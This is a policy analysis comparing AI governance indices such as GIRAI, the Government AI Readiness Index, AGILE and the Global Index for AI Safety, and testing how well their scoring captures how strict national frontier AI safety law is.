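| Gender gap in mobile internet use | Enabling Conditions | 2% |
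| Cybersecurity | Enabling Conditions | 1.2% |
| Global Peace Index | Enabling Conditions | 1.2% |

These weights express a judgement about responsible AI as a whole. For the first edition, members of the core team each distributed 100 points among the pillars. Government frameworks and actions together received 80 points, and non-state actors received 20. For the second edition, the team moved 20 of the government points and 10 of the non-state points to Enabling Conditions, which had previously adjusted the pillar scores and had no weight of its own. Adeleke and colleagues reason that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI and that general conditions affect whether it can work. That view is sensible for a human rights index, but it gives a country's low-carbon electricity the same weight as its AI safety rules. In the team's own tests, leaving out low-carbon electricity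 changed countries' ranks more than leaving out any other single indicator.

A club could not rely on the Trust and Safety subtotal to measure the stringency of a country's AI safety regime, because Safety and Security makes up only 15% of it. The rest includes policies on legal redress and misinformation, civil society activity, consumer protection and how peaceful the country is.

### The 22 points for a safety rule

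Each policy indicator has a raw score from 0 to 22, with up to 16 points for frameworks and up to 6 for initiatives. The table shows the maximum for each element and how many points that maximum adds to the 100-point total when the indicator is Safety and Security.

| Element | Raw points | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 | 1.64 |
| Applies across sectors, not to one | 1 | 0.14 |
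| Government consulted stakeholders | 1 | 0.14 |
| Text provides for implementation | 1 | 0.14 |
| Covers the indicator's themes | 1 | 0.14 |
| Government initiatives, 2 points each | 6 | 0.82 |
| Total | 22 | 3.00 |

Document type accounts for more than half of the points. A binding law earns 12 points, a non-binding strategy at least 10, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. A binding document scores one point more than a non-binding document of the same type, so the binding force of a safety rule adds about 0.14 points out of 100.

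The rule's coverage carries the same weight. Researchers check a framework against up to four themes, depending on the indicator, and give each theme 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage or 0 for none. The coverage score is the average. If an indicator has four themes, a government that amends its safety law to fully cover a missing one gains a quarter of a raw point, or 0.03 points out of 100.

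None of the elements measures cost or constraint. The scoring has no variable for the size of fines, the threshold above which a developer has duties, or the difference between publishing a safety framework and submitting to an independent audit. A law requiring a one-page notice from AI developers and a law requiring yearly inspections would each earn 12 points for type, and could earn identical marks for everything else. The EPS index, by contrast, scores an emission limit by how tight it is.

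A framework also counts as soon as a government adopts it. Adopted texts and drafts score differently, but duties that already apply score the same as duties that will start in two years.

### How a frontier safety law would score

Two more rules affect a law aimed at frontier developers. If a country has only one framework for an indicator, and it applies only to companies or only to the state, Adeleke and colleagues halve the framework's points. If a country has two frameworks, they average the two scores without halving either. They assume that the two frameworks complement each other and so deserve equal weight.

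Suppose a national law requires independent audits of the most capable models, binds only private developers, and earns every available mark. This example leaves out initiatives for now.

| What the country has on Safety and Security | Raw points | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding strategy for companies and the state | 14 | 1.91 |
| Binding audit law for private developers only | 16 ÷ 2 = 8 | 1.09 |
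| Both of these | (14 + 16) ÷ 2 = 15 | 2.05 |
| The audit law and a guideline | (16 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12.5 | 1.70 |
| Binding law for companies and the state | 16 | 2.18 |
| The same law and a guideline | (16 + 9) ÷ 2 = 12.5 | 1.70 |

A country with only the strategy scores higher than a country with only the audit law. Passing the law adds 0.14 points if the country already has the strategy. A guideline, if the researcher records it, raises the score of the country with the narrow law and lowers the score of the country with the broad one. The halving rule makes sense for GIRAI, since an index of responsible AI should measure whether the police follow the same rules as companies. It would mislead a club, because frontier safety laws mostly apply to companies.

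A law of this kind might also count towards other indicators, such as impact assessments or transparency, and earn a similar number of points on each. Even so, a strict law on a few topics adds only a few points, far fewer than a country would gain by covering many topics.

### One strategy for all seventeen topics

Suppose a government publishes a single non-binding strategy that fully covers all 17 policy indicators. The strategy applies to companies and the state, with no exemption for defence, and the government consulted the public on it. It names a body to carry it out and includes a plan, a budget and arrangements for monitoring. On each indicator, the strategy earns 10 points for document type and 4 for everything else, or 14 of the 22 available. The AI Policy pillar is worth 60 points out of 100, so the strategy adds 14 ÷ 22 × 60, or about 38 points, even if the government has done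 nothing to carry it out.

Adams and colleagues give the world average as roughly 35. A country with the strategy would exceed that even if it scored zero on everything else. Average enabling conditions, worth about 17 points, would bring its total to around 55, close to Canada's final score.

If the government had instead passed a binding law of the same breadth, it would score 16 of the 22 points on each indicator, or about 44 in total. Turning every promise in the strategy into a legal duty would add 5 to 6 points.

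No real strategy is likely to reach this maximum. Peru's AI decree covers 13 indicators, the most of any adopted framework in the developing countries that Adams and colleagues class as the Global South. A defence exemption would reduce a perfect strategy's contribution by a tenth, to about 34 points. If the strategy applied only to government bodies, most of its marks would fall by half. Even a strategy that earned only the 10 points for its type on each topic would add 27 points.

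European Union members show how breadth affects a score. The team accepted the EU's AI Act, Digital Services Act and data protection regulation as binding frameworks for ten indicators. Together these indicators carry 33% of the weight, so at full marks EU law would give each member state 24 points without any action by its own parliament or ministries. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these regulations explain much of the EU countries' strong performance. They also estimate that the AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which coverage became enforceable between the two editions, and warn that it may hide how little binding law other countries have adopted.

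### Implementation

The second edition covers implementation in more detail than the first. Researchers can now record up to three government initiatives for each framework, while the first edition allowed one per topic. Initiatives account for 6 points, or 27%, of each policy indicator and about 16 of the 100 points overall.

The score depends on the number of initiatives, regardless of their type. An independent oversight body and a training workshop each earn 2 points, so a country that ran three workshops on AI safety would earn 6 points, while a country that only set up a regulator would earn 2. This matters in practice because governments mostly provide workshops. Among countries that had put frameworks into practice in some way, Adams and colleagues found training courses and workshops in 70, independent oversight bodies in 28, and monitoring and evaluation systems in 22.

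Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, argues in a foreword to Adams and colleagues' report that GIRAI's most valuable choice was to look at whether frameworks reach people, not simply whether they exist. He warns that governments may stop at publishing a commitment once they get credit for it. The data support his warning, since researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases worldwide where a framework is active, and in 45% in the Global South. These percentages come from counting the evidence directly, not from the composite score. The composite score gives 16 points for texts and 6 for action, so a country can earn all the points for texts without earning those for action.

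Adams and colleagues themselves preferred counts to scores in reporting their findings. They explain that a statement such as "55 countries have a framework on children's rights" is clearer than an average score, and that scoring evidence involves choices readers may not be able to see.

### National conditions and the penalty for misuse

The average country scores about 28 on GIRAI's AI Policy pillar, which contributes about 17 points to its total. Slightly more than half of a typical GIRAI score therefore comes from outside that pillar, mainly from the 15 statistics under Enabling Conditions. Readers can reconstruct the totals from the pillar scores that Adams and colleagues publish.

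| Country | AI Policy (60%) | CSO Engagement (10%) | Enabling Conditions (30%) | Total before penalty | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 76.5 | 57.9 | 85.2 | 77.2 | 0.90 | 69.5 |
| United States | 51.1 | 48.1 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 0.93 | 53.3 |
| Nigeria | 51.2 | 26.9 | 41.8 | 45.9 | 1 | 45.9 |
| New Zealand | 29.9 | 25.1 | 84.5 | 45.8 | 1 | 45.8 |
| China | 50.9 | 33.3 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 0.90 | 43.6 |
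| Kosovo | 0 | 3.1 | 60.9 | 18.6 | 1 | 18.6 |

Nigeria and New Zealand score a tenth of a point apart, Nigeria because of its AI policies and New Zealand because of its strong institutions, clean electricity and widespread internet access. The United States and China are almost level on AI policy, so the ten-point gap between their final scores comes almost entirely from civil society, general conditions and the penalty. Kosovo earned no points for AI policy, and nearly all of its score comes from Enabling Conditions. The team had no Kosovo figures for seven of the 15 statistics in that category and used estimates, usually the average of countries in the same region and income group.

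Some enabling conditions matter to a club, because a country with weak courts may not enforce its AI laws. The rule-of-law indicator partly captures this. But GIRAI adds the pillars together, so a country gets points for good courts even if it has no AI law for them to enforce. A club would want to multiply the two scores, so that strong courts raised a country's total if it had a strict law and added nothing if it didn't.

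Adeleke and colleagues defend adding the pillar scores on the ground that AI governance is young and many countries score zero on many indicators. They tested a geometric average, which multiplies the pillar scores and so penalizes a very low score on any one of them. It changed the results more than almost any other method they tried, and they kept the ordinary average. The wider statistical review, which included these tests, found the index coherent. It covered matters such as whether indicators overlap and how far ranks change under other methods. It did not test whether the score matches the strictness of the law.

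The penalty is the only element that other scores cannot fully offset. Researchers looked for credible reports of government misuse of AI in seven categories, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI weapons, and recorded at most one case per category for each country. One case reduces a country's total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. They found cases in 35 countries. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

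A single case of misuse, whatever its severity, takes 3 points from a country with 75, as many as the entire Safety and Security indicator is worth. The Netherlands and China both lose 10%, the maximum, because each has four categories on record. Without the penalty, the Netherlands would have the highest score in the index. Adams and colleagues admit that a government guilty of serious abuses can still score fairly well, and that open countries may look worse because journalists and campaigners can find out what the government is doing. They argue that leaving misuse out would be worse, as a government's responsibilities include not harming people with AI. The penalty mostly doesn't measure what a club needs to know, since police use of facial recognition, though serious, reveals little about the rules for companies that train frontier models.

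A club could instead ignore the total score and use the underlying records. The public dataset lists, for each country, whether there is a framework on safety and security, whether it is binding, whom it applies to and whether it exempts defence. Filtering for binding safety rules that apply to companies would take minutes and produce a much better list of candidates than the ranking does. The club would still have to read each law to find out what it requires.

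### The Government AI Readiness Index

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index aims to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026). Earlier editions considered only public services. The 2025 edition covers 195 countries with 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | a national AI plan, resources for it, international cooperation |
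| Governance | principles that protect rights, public sector practice, support for compliance |
| AI Infrastructure | computing power, technical infrastructure, data |
| Public Sector Adoption | testing and scaling AI in government, online services |
| Development and Diffusion | the AI industry, skills, research, wider use |
| Resilience | handling social and environmental effects, preparing for new security risks |

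Infrastructure, adoption and diffusion are about building and using AI, so a country with large data centres and successful AI companies does well on them. Iida and colleagues attribute the United States' first place to its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure. In effect, a country scores higher for having frontier developers.

The Governance and Resilience pillars come closer to what a club would want to know, but Iida and colleagues deliberately avoid preferring hard law. They note that some governments will regulate AI by statute while others will pursue similar goals through "soft law" (guidelines, codes and other non-binding measures), and they want the index to recognise several paths to readiness. This makes sense if the aim is to advise 195 governments with very different legal traditions, but it removes the distinction between binding and non-binding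 measures, which a measure of stringency would need most. All 27 EU members come under the same AI Act, but their Governance scores range from 70.6 for Croatia to 94.6 for Ireland, so the pillar must largely reflect things other than the Act.

Policy Capacity scores appear to depend heavily on whether a government has a visible AI programme. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score 100, while Switzerland, which is generally considered well administered, scores 39.

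Oxford Insights' formula for the total is less clear than GIRAI's. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition used 40 indicators in three pillars (government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure) and took plain averages at each level, so the last two pillars carried two-thirds of the weight. The 2025 total is not a plain average of the six pillars. Kazakhstan's pillar scores average 59.6, but its total is 56.7, as The Astana Times' *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness* reported. Some pillars must count more than others, or the averaging must happen at another level.

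Changes of method make it hard to compare a country's results from year to year. China rose from 23rd in 2024 to 8th in 2025. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of China's capabilities, and think even 8th place understates them because outsiders cannot easily see what the Chinese government is doing. But the index's question, indicators and pillars all changed between the two editions, so the new method could explain some of the rise. GIRAI has the same problem, and Adeleke and colleagues advise against comparing its total scores across editions.

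Ordinary mistakes can also change a country's ranking. Oxford Insights published its 2025 Government AI Readiness Index in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026, explaining that the earlier scores and rankings were incorrect. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) had already reported the Philippines as 49th and China as 6th. The corrected version ranks the Philippines 43rd. A club that had admitted the top 45 countries in December would have excluded the Philippines and had to reopen its decision within weeks.

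### The AGILE Index and the Global Index for AI Safety

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) is one of two related indices that concentrate more on governance. The project began in 2023, and its first edition, in February 2024, covered 14 countries. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries at different income levels and stages of technological development, using 43 indicators grouped into 17 dimensions and four pillars. The evidence includes policy documents.

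Its sister, the Global Index for AI Safety, has the name closest to what a club would want. It appeared in February 2025, also covers 40 countries, and has six pillars, one of which, existential safety, covers risks to humanity's survival. GIRAI has no indicator for this, and no pillar of the Government AI Readiness Index mentions it by name. Only this index has a heading for the central concern of a club worried about catastrophic risk.

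Existential safety would still be only one of six pillars. If the pillars counted equally, it would be worth just under 17 points out of 100, and a country that scored zero on it could still score up to 83 overall. Preparedness is also broader than stringency, since a government can fund safety research, take part in international talks and make emergency plans without requiring anything of developers. These are good things to do, and an index of AI safety should probably count them, but a club could learn little from them about whether a company would save money by moving there.

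The index's date also limits what it can measure. In February 2025, California had not yet enacted SB 53, and the EU had not begun to apply the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. An index from that month could record plans and institutions, but very little law on frontier AI was in force to compare.

An index of forty countries would also cover too few for a club that any state could apply to join. GIRAI covers 135, which is a large part of its appeal, but to include that many it grades what they have in common. Most of them have an AI strategy, but hardly any have a frontier safety regime.

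### Indices of capability and indices of governance

People who study indices already distinguish between these purposes. Puerta Pereira classes the Government AI Readiness Index with measures of AI development and adoption, alongside the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, and puts GIRAI under governance and responsibility. Stanford University's AI Index Report and Tortoise Media's Global AI Index cover both. The OECD (2026) describes the AI index it released in February 2026 as a measure of national AI capabilities and of progress on the AI principles its members have agreed. Its environmental policy index, by contrast, is based on a definition of stringency.

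The Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index assesses whether national policies and practices fit democratic values. Its aims are closer to GIRAI's, and a government could score well by protecting citizens from the state's own use of AI without regulating frontier developers.

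## Country rankings compared with one another and with the law

If governance indices measured how strict a country's AI safety rules are, indices built by different teams should rank countries in roughly the same order and give similar scores to countries under the same law. The published rankings do badly on both tests, although many of the mismatches come from reasonable choices by people who were measuring something else.

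### The United States and China in five rankings

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai released a new ranking of 40 countries on 17 July 2026. According to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), it scores countries on capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability, which the centre arranges as a ladder with capability at the bottom. The United States came first and China second. The latest AGILE Index, Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (2025), reverses that order.

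| Index | Where its publisher is based | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIRAI 2026 | South Africa | 135 | 27th | 42nd |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | United Kingdom | 195 | 1st | 8th |
| Global Index for AI Safety 2025 | China | 40 | 1st | 3rd |
| AGILE Index 2025 | China | 40 | 2nd | 1st |
| Fudan centre's index 2026 | China | 40 | 1st | 2nd |

Four of the five indices put the United States and China near the top. These four also give credit for AI research, industry or technical capability, which the two countries have more of than anyone else. GIRAI gives no credit for these and deducts points for government misuse of AI. A club that used GIRAI would rank the United States and China, which build most of the world's frontier models, behind Colombia, which is 26th.

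### How far the rankings agree

The next table covers twelve countries that matter for frontier AI because they build models or have the money and computing power to attract developers.

| Country | GIRAI 2026 | Readiness Index 2025 | Global Index for AI Safety 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 42 | 8 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 9 |
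| South Korea | 37 | 5 | 4 |
| Japan | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| Canada | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| Singapore | 40 | 7 | 6 |
| Israel | 41 | 16 | 23 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 19 | 19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 67 | 15 | 11 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two country rankings agree, as a single number. It equals 1 when the two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one list is the reverse of the other. The calculation uses only the countries that appear on both lists, renumbered from the top of each. If *n* is the number of these countries and *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each country's two positions, the correlation is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

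The correlation between GIRAI and the readiness index is 0.87 across the 132 countries they both cover, but much of it comes from the gap between rich and poor countries. The ten lowest countries in GIRAI, which include South Sudan, Afghanistan and Haiti, all rank 144th or lower in the readiness index. Agreement about these countries is of little use to a club concerned with frontier AI.

The results differ for the 35 countries that appear in GIRAI, the readiness index and the Global Index for AI Safety. Most of these countries are large or wealthy.

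| Comparison | Countries | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GIRAI and the readiness index | 132 | 0.87 |
| GIRAI and the readiness index | 35 | 0.46 |
| Readiness index and the safety index | 35 | 0.74 |
| GIRAI and the safety index | 35 | 0.02 |

For GIRAI and the safety index, *D* is 7,026, so the correlation is 1 − 42,156 / 42,840, or 0.02. A country's rank in one is almost no help in predicting its rank in the other. Norway is 1st in GIRAI and 28th of 40 in the safety index, Ireland is 3rd and 29th, and Belgium is 16th and 39th. China and Saudi Arabia rank higher in the safety index than in GIRAI.

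### Concept, error and interest

Most of the disagreement probably arises because the publishers set out to measure different things. One check is to compare only the parts that sound most alike, GIRAI's AI Policy pillar and the readiness index's Governance pillar. Judging by their headings, both leave out computing power, industry and general national conditions. Across the same 35 countries, the two pillars have a correlation of 0.50, barely higher than the 0.46 for the full scores.

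The two teams also judge AI governance itself differently. Of the 35 countries, Saudi Arabia has the fifth-highest Governance score in the readiness index but is 31st on GIRAI's AI Policy pillar. Chile is 9th on AI Policy but last on Governance. Ireland has the highest Governance score of all 195 countries in the readiness index, but Zeng and colleagues class it as a "Governance Shortfaller", a country whose AI development has outrun its policies.

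Errors in the published figures explain much less of the disagreement between rankings. Cruz reported the withdrawn readiness ranking for 17 Asian countries. In the corrected ranking by Iida and colleagues, those countries moved by a median of three places, and Viet Nam moved the most, from 57th to 45th. GIRAI's published figures also contain small inconsistencies. The Global Center on AI Governance's press release for the index, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, gives Norway 74.66, while the report gives 75.26, though Norway ranks first on either figure. Errors of this size cannot explain why China is 8th in one ranking and 42nd in another.

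The effect of the publishers' interests is harder to judge. Four Chinese institutes produce the AGILE Index with money from a national science programme and the city of Beijing. China's central government and Shanghai's municipal government back the Fudan centre. According to China Daily, the centre's report praises China's approach as more open and inclusive than a race for technological dominance. British and Canadian public money paid for much of GIRAI.

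The rankings offer weak evidence that indices favour their home countries. GIRAI ranks South Africa, where it is based, 77th, and the Fudan centre ranked the United States above China. China did overtake the United States in the AGILE Index between 2024 and 2025, but Zeng and colleagues give a checkable reason, which is that the United States repealed its 2023 executive order on AI safety and lost points for legislation.

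Interests are more likely to influence an index through its choice of indicators, even if no one intends it. The AGILE Index counts public trust in AI and optimism about it as signs of effective governance, and surveys find more of both in China than in most rich countries. Public fear of AI might equally be a sign that people expect their government to act. The index also rewards countries for publishing open models, and China has half of the influential ones that Zeng and colleagues counted. This could cause trouble for a club even without proof of bias, because any excluded government could point to who paid for the index.

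### European Union members under one set of rules

The EU offers a natural test of these indices because its AI Act places the same duties on developers of general-purpose models in every member state. The European Commission, not national regulators, enforces those duties. An index that measured the strictness of frontier rules should therefore give all members the same score.

In GIRAI, EU countries range from Italy, 2nd with 72.7 points, to Croatia, 35th with 48.1. The spread is wider in the readiness index, from France in 2nd place to Slovakia in 73rd. In the safety index, France is 8th of 40 and Belgium 39th. A club that admitted countries one by one on any of these rankings could accept one EU country and refuse another, although a developer would owe the same duties in both.

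Of the 24.6 points between Italy and Croatia in GIRAI, the AI Policy pillar accounts for 19.3, civil society for 4.6, and national conditions for less than one. Both countries get credit for EU law on ten policy indicators, so the AI Policy gap must come from the seven indicators without EU-wide rules and from what each government has done to put rules into practice.

The subtotals support this explanation. EU law covers all four policy indicators under Trust and Safety, and the 20 EU members in the published table score between 68 and 84 there. It covers none of the three policy indicators on the government's own use of AI, and members' scores on that dimension range from 22 for Croatia to 78 for France. GIRAI's researchers therefore seem to have credited shared EU law consistently. The total score also includes matters such as public procurement and training for civil servants, on which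 EU governments actually differ.

If a club used the Trust and Safety subtotal instead, EU members would stay together, but Nigeria would score the same as South Korea (both 63.5) and higher than the United States (59.2).

### Norway, the Kyrgyz Republic and South Korea

Norway has the highest GIRAI score in the world. It is outside the EU, and EU regulations bind it only after the parties to the European Economic Area agreement add them to that agreement. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless list Norway, along with 14 EU members, as already enforcing the AI Act in 2025, when most of the Act's duties did not yet apply even inside the EU.

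Norway ranks first in GIRAI because it has the best national conditions of the 135 countries, at 94 points out of 100, and because researchers found no record of government misuse of AI there. Frontier rules do not explain its lead. Four EU countries (the Netherlands, Italy, France and Germany) score higher on AI Policy. Without the deductions for misuse, Norway would come third, behind the Netherlands and France.

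The Kyrgyz Republic ranks 31st with 51.6 points, and South Korea ranks 37th with 47.7. South Korea passed a comprehensive AI statute, the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence, in December 2024, to apply from January 2026. The Kyrgyz score also has a legal basis. Adams and colleagues describe the country's Digital Code of 2025 as a binding law that lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. The code also requires risk assessments for AI systems, including their environmental effects.

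The Kyrgyz Republic leads South Korea overall because it scores 27 points higher on Inclusion and Diversity and 15 points higher on Ethics and Sustainability. South Korea is ahead on the other three dimensions, including Trust and Safety by two points. The readiness index ranks South Korea 5th and the Kyrgyz Republic 119th. That order is expected, but much of the gap comes from infrastructure and industry rather than the stringency of the law. Neither index compares what the two laws require of a company that trains a frontier model.

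### One score for the United States

GIRAI excludes state laws, so SB 53 did not raise the United States' score, although California's governor signed it on 29 September 2025, one day before the evidence period closed. The AGILE Index also assesses legislation at the national level. An index that counts only national measures would lower the US score for 2025 because the federal executive order was repealed that January, even though the binding duties California adopted eight months later made the law stricter for several of the world's leading AI developers.

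A club could not fix this by just adding state laws to the national score. Counting California's law would make sense for the large developers based there, because it reaches them. But it would be wrong to treat a frontier developer as covered everywhere in the United States because of one state's statute, without checking whom that statute reaches and what happens if the developer moves. Averaging over fifty states would be worse, since most have no frontier developer.

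### What defenders of the indices can reply

GIRAI can be defended against most of these tests on the ground that its purpose is to assess human rights. Adams and colleagues ask readers to treat the result as a measure of publicly verifiable conditions, not as a full account of AI activity in a country. On that reading, Norway may well deserve first place, and the Kyrgyz Republic deserves credit for a law that lets citizens challenge an automated decision. The low correlation between GIRAI and the safety index doesn't count against either index, because two sound measures of different things need not agree.

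The age of the data is a weaker defence, because the EU and South Korea had adopted their laws before the September 2025 cut-off, and SB 53 also fell within the period. Newer data would still leave out state laws and would not make the total score weigh strictness more heavily.

### Evidence of rules in practice

Unlike a reading of statutes, GIRAI offers evidence about whether governments act on what they adopt. A framework counts towards the worldwide implementation rate of 55% if it has at least one related government activity. Adams and colleagues recorded 691 such activities in the 104 countries that have a framework.

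The share of countries that have implemented their frameworks appears to vary by subject. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 24 of the 55 countries with frameworks on gender and AI, and in 29 of the 49 with frameworks on misinformation and violence. Transparency rules are the most common kind of framework, present in 78 countries, but the researchers found no evidence of implementation in 60% of those countries.

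The contrast is sharpest in Africa, where the Global Center on AI Governance reports that governments have implemented about 20% of their frameworks on ethics and sustainability but 66% of those on labour and skills. Skills programmes are easier to start than oversight and provoke less resistance from companies or ministries.

Sixty-nine countries have a framework on safety and security, and 48 have some government initiative in that area. An initiative counts even where no framework exists, so at most 48 of the 69 can have implemented theirs. About 30 countries, including Libya, Nepal and Bhutan, have gained a framework since the index's first edition. Only a few jurisdictions regulate frontier developers, so having a "safety" framework is a very poor guide to which countries do.

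The 55% figure probably overstates enforcement because it counts workshops, though it could understate enforcement where regulators publish little about their work. It also misses the Commission's enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because Adams and colleagues assess implementation country by country even when the framework is an EU law. A Commission investigation would not raise any country's score, while a seminar held by a Croatian ministry would raise Croatia's.

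### Scores and national income

Richer countries generally score higher. Zeng and colleagues plotted AGILE scores against GDP per person and found a positive relationship, though some countries scored higher or lower than their income would predict. The average GIRAI score is 55 in developed economies and 27 in developing ones. Brazil is the only country in GIRAI's top 20 that the World Bank does not class as high-income.

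| AGILE 2025 pillar | High-income average | Middle-income average |
|---|---|---|
| AI development level | 48 | 24 |
| Governance environment | 71 | 72 |
| Governance instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Governance effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

The largest gap is in how much AI a country develops, which has nothing to do with strictness. The 20-point gap in governance instruments is more relevant and may reflect a real difference, because wealthy states have more lawyers and regulators. GIRAI's records support that reading. Where a framework covers a topic, it is binding in 58% of cases in developed economies and 22% in developing ones.

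A score that mostly follows income would be of limited use to a club, which could look up income itself. The club needs to identify the exceptions, especially rich countries with light rules, because a frontier developer looking to relocate would need electricity, chips and capital. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can offer some or all of these. They rank 7th, 19th and 15th in the readiness index, and 40th, 55th and 67th in GIRAI.

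## Scoring the text of frontier AI laws directly

The published indices mix a country's laws with its wealth, institutions and AI industry. A club could exclude the other factors by scoring only what the text of the rules requires of developers. Researchers have begun to code AI laws in this way.

### A rubric for eight jurisdictions

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, give detailed instructions for scoring a country's AI rules. They developed the method on China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

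Evaluators score a portfolio of every official instrument that a government had adopted by a fixed date: statutes, executive orders, guidance, and regulators' mandates and budgets. They list the instruments and fix the date before scoring, so they cannot add a favourable document after seeing a weak result. The date matters most where policy changes quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI required some developers to report on training and safety until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so portfolios dated December 2024 and February 2025 would correctly receive different scores.

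The rubric has 25 criteria in five categories: risk governance and safety, feasibility, scope, user rights, and socioeconomic impact and innovation. Each criterion has sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 to 5 using the same ordered descriptions ("anchors") throughout.

| Score | Anchor | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent | no relevant provision after a defined search |
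| 2 | Minimal | a mention of the issue, without a specific commitment or responsible body |
| 3 | Basic | a concrete provision with incomplete scope or authority |
| 4 | Substantial | clear provisions that show how the commitment operates |
| 5 | Comprehensive | a detailed procedure with responsible actors, scope and, where relevant, enforcement |

The anchors rank provisions, but the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this but still average the scores. By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, the criteria within each category are weighted equally, and so are the sub-criteria within each criterion.

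Prabhakar and colleagues keep a rule's legal force separate from its detail. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework describes good practice at length but is not binding, so it would get 2 for legal force, while the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5. These are the only scores in the paper. They have not yet scored a complete portfolio for any of the eight jurisdictions.

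Separating legal force from detail is sensible, but the default weights give force almost no effect on the total. It is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in one of the five categories. Its weight is therefore at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or about 0.8%. A country that moved from 2 to 5 on legal force would raise its total by no more than 0.025 on the five-point scale. Innovation and economic policy share a category that counts for as much as safety. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend reading the category results before the total, and allow other weights if the evaluator declares them in advance and publishes the default result too.

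If evaluators cannot tell whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This avoids lowering a government's score because it publishes in a language nobody on the team reads well, but it can also inflate the score of a government that keeps its rules secret. Suppose a country earns 4 on each of three sub-criteria and has an unpublished rule that would earn 1 on the fourth. Its average is 4, but with full information it would be 3.25. Evaluators must therefore report what share of the items they could score.

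Two evaluators must also score each portfolio separately and calculate how far they agree before discussing their differences. The suggested measure is weighted kappa, which compares their disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If the average squared gap between their scores is 0.5, and shuffling one evaluator's scores at random would make it 2, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nobody has yet run this test on the rubric, and Prabhakar and colleagues warn against reading anything into small score differences until somebody does.

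They also state that the method covers what a portfolio provides on paper and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes. A well-drafted law could therefore score highly in a country that ignores it, while guidance that companies follow closely could score too low.

### A taxonomy, a monthly map and two sets of coded rules

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies five legal instruments by eleven metrics, including adoption status, reach, enforcement, sanctions and the degree of public consultation. Its researchers chose only features that took little discretion to assess, interviewed regulators and independent experts, and settled differences between coders in team meetings. Such meetings do not show how often a second team would reach the same answers.

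This work also goes out of date quickly. Of the five instruments, only the EU's AI Act and China's measures on generative AI are in force. President Trump revoked the American executive order, Canada's AI and Data Act lapsed in Parliament in January 2025, and Brazil's bill had still not become law by July 2026.

Having a language model do the reading makes it possible to cover far more countries. In *AI Regulation Map*, riadeane (2026), a software engineer in Chile, describes a website that scores 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. Each dimension is the average of four sub-indicators with written definitions. Three of the dimensions make up a "maturity index": how far regulation has progressed, how many kinds of policy instrument the government uses, and how actively it enforces its rules. Enforcement therefore makes up a third of the index, a far larger share than legal force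 has in Prabhakar and colleagues' total.

Anthropic's model Claude does the research. On the first of each month, it updates any country whose record is old or rests on little evidence. Where the OECD's policy database has an entry, it scores from that. Each country has a confidence label. The engineer, who has no policy background, calls the results unaudited and says that the model can misread or miss things, especially in other languages. Anthropic is also one of the companies that frontier laws regulate, and a government with a low score could easily object on that ground.

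A score of 5 on the map means that a country matches the two or three most advanced jurisdictions at the time. A country's score can therefore fall without any change in its laws if another country moves ahead. The EPS index has this weakness only between editions.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* is one of two larger projects that record provisions without ranking countries. It covers 101 instruments and codes individual provisions by the duty imposed, who bears it and whether it is binding. It records a duty as absent only after a predefined search, and outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have economy-wide provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, but none is binding. The EU, counted as one of the twenty jurisdictions,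 is the only one that requires model developers to evaluate their models.

The researchers built the mapping's categories partly from the EU's AI Act, and they acknowledge that this is one reason the EU covers them most completely. A scoring rubric would likewise tend to favour the jurisdiction it was drawn from. One based on California's law would score laws on published safety frameworks, and one based on Chinese rules would score them on filing and content.

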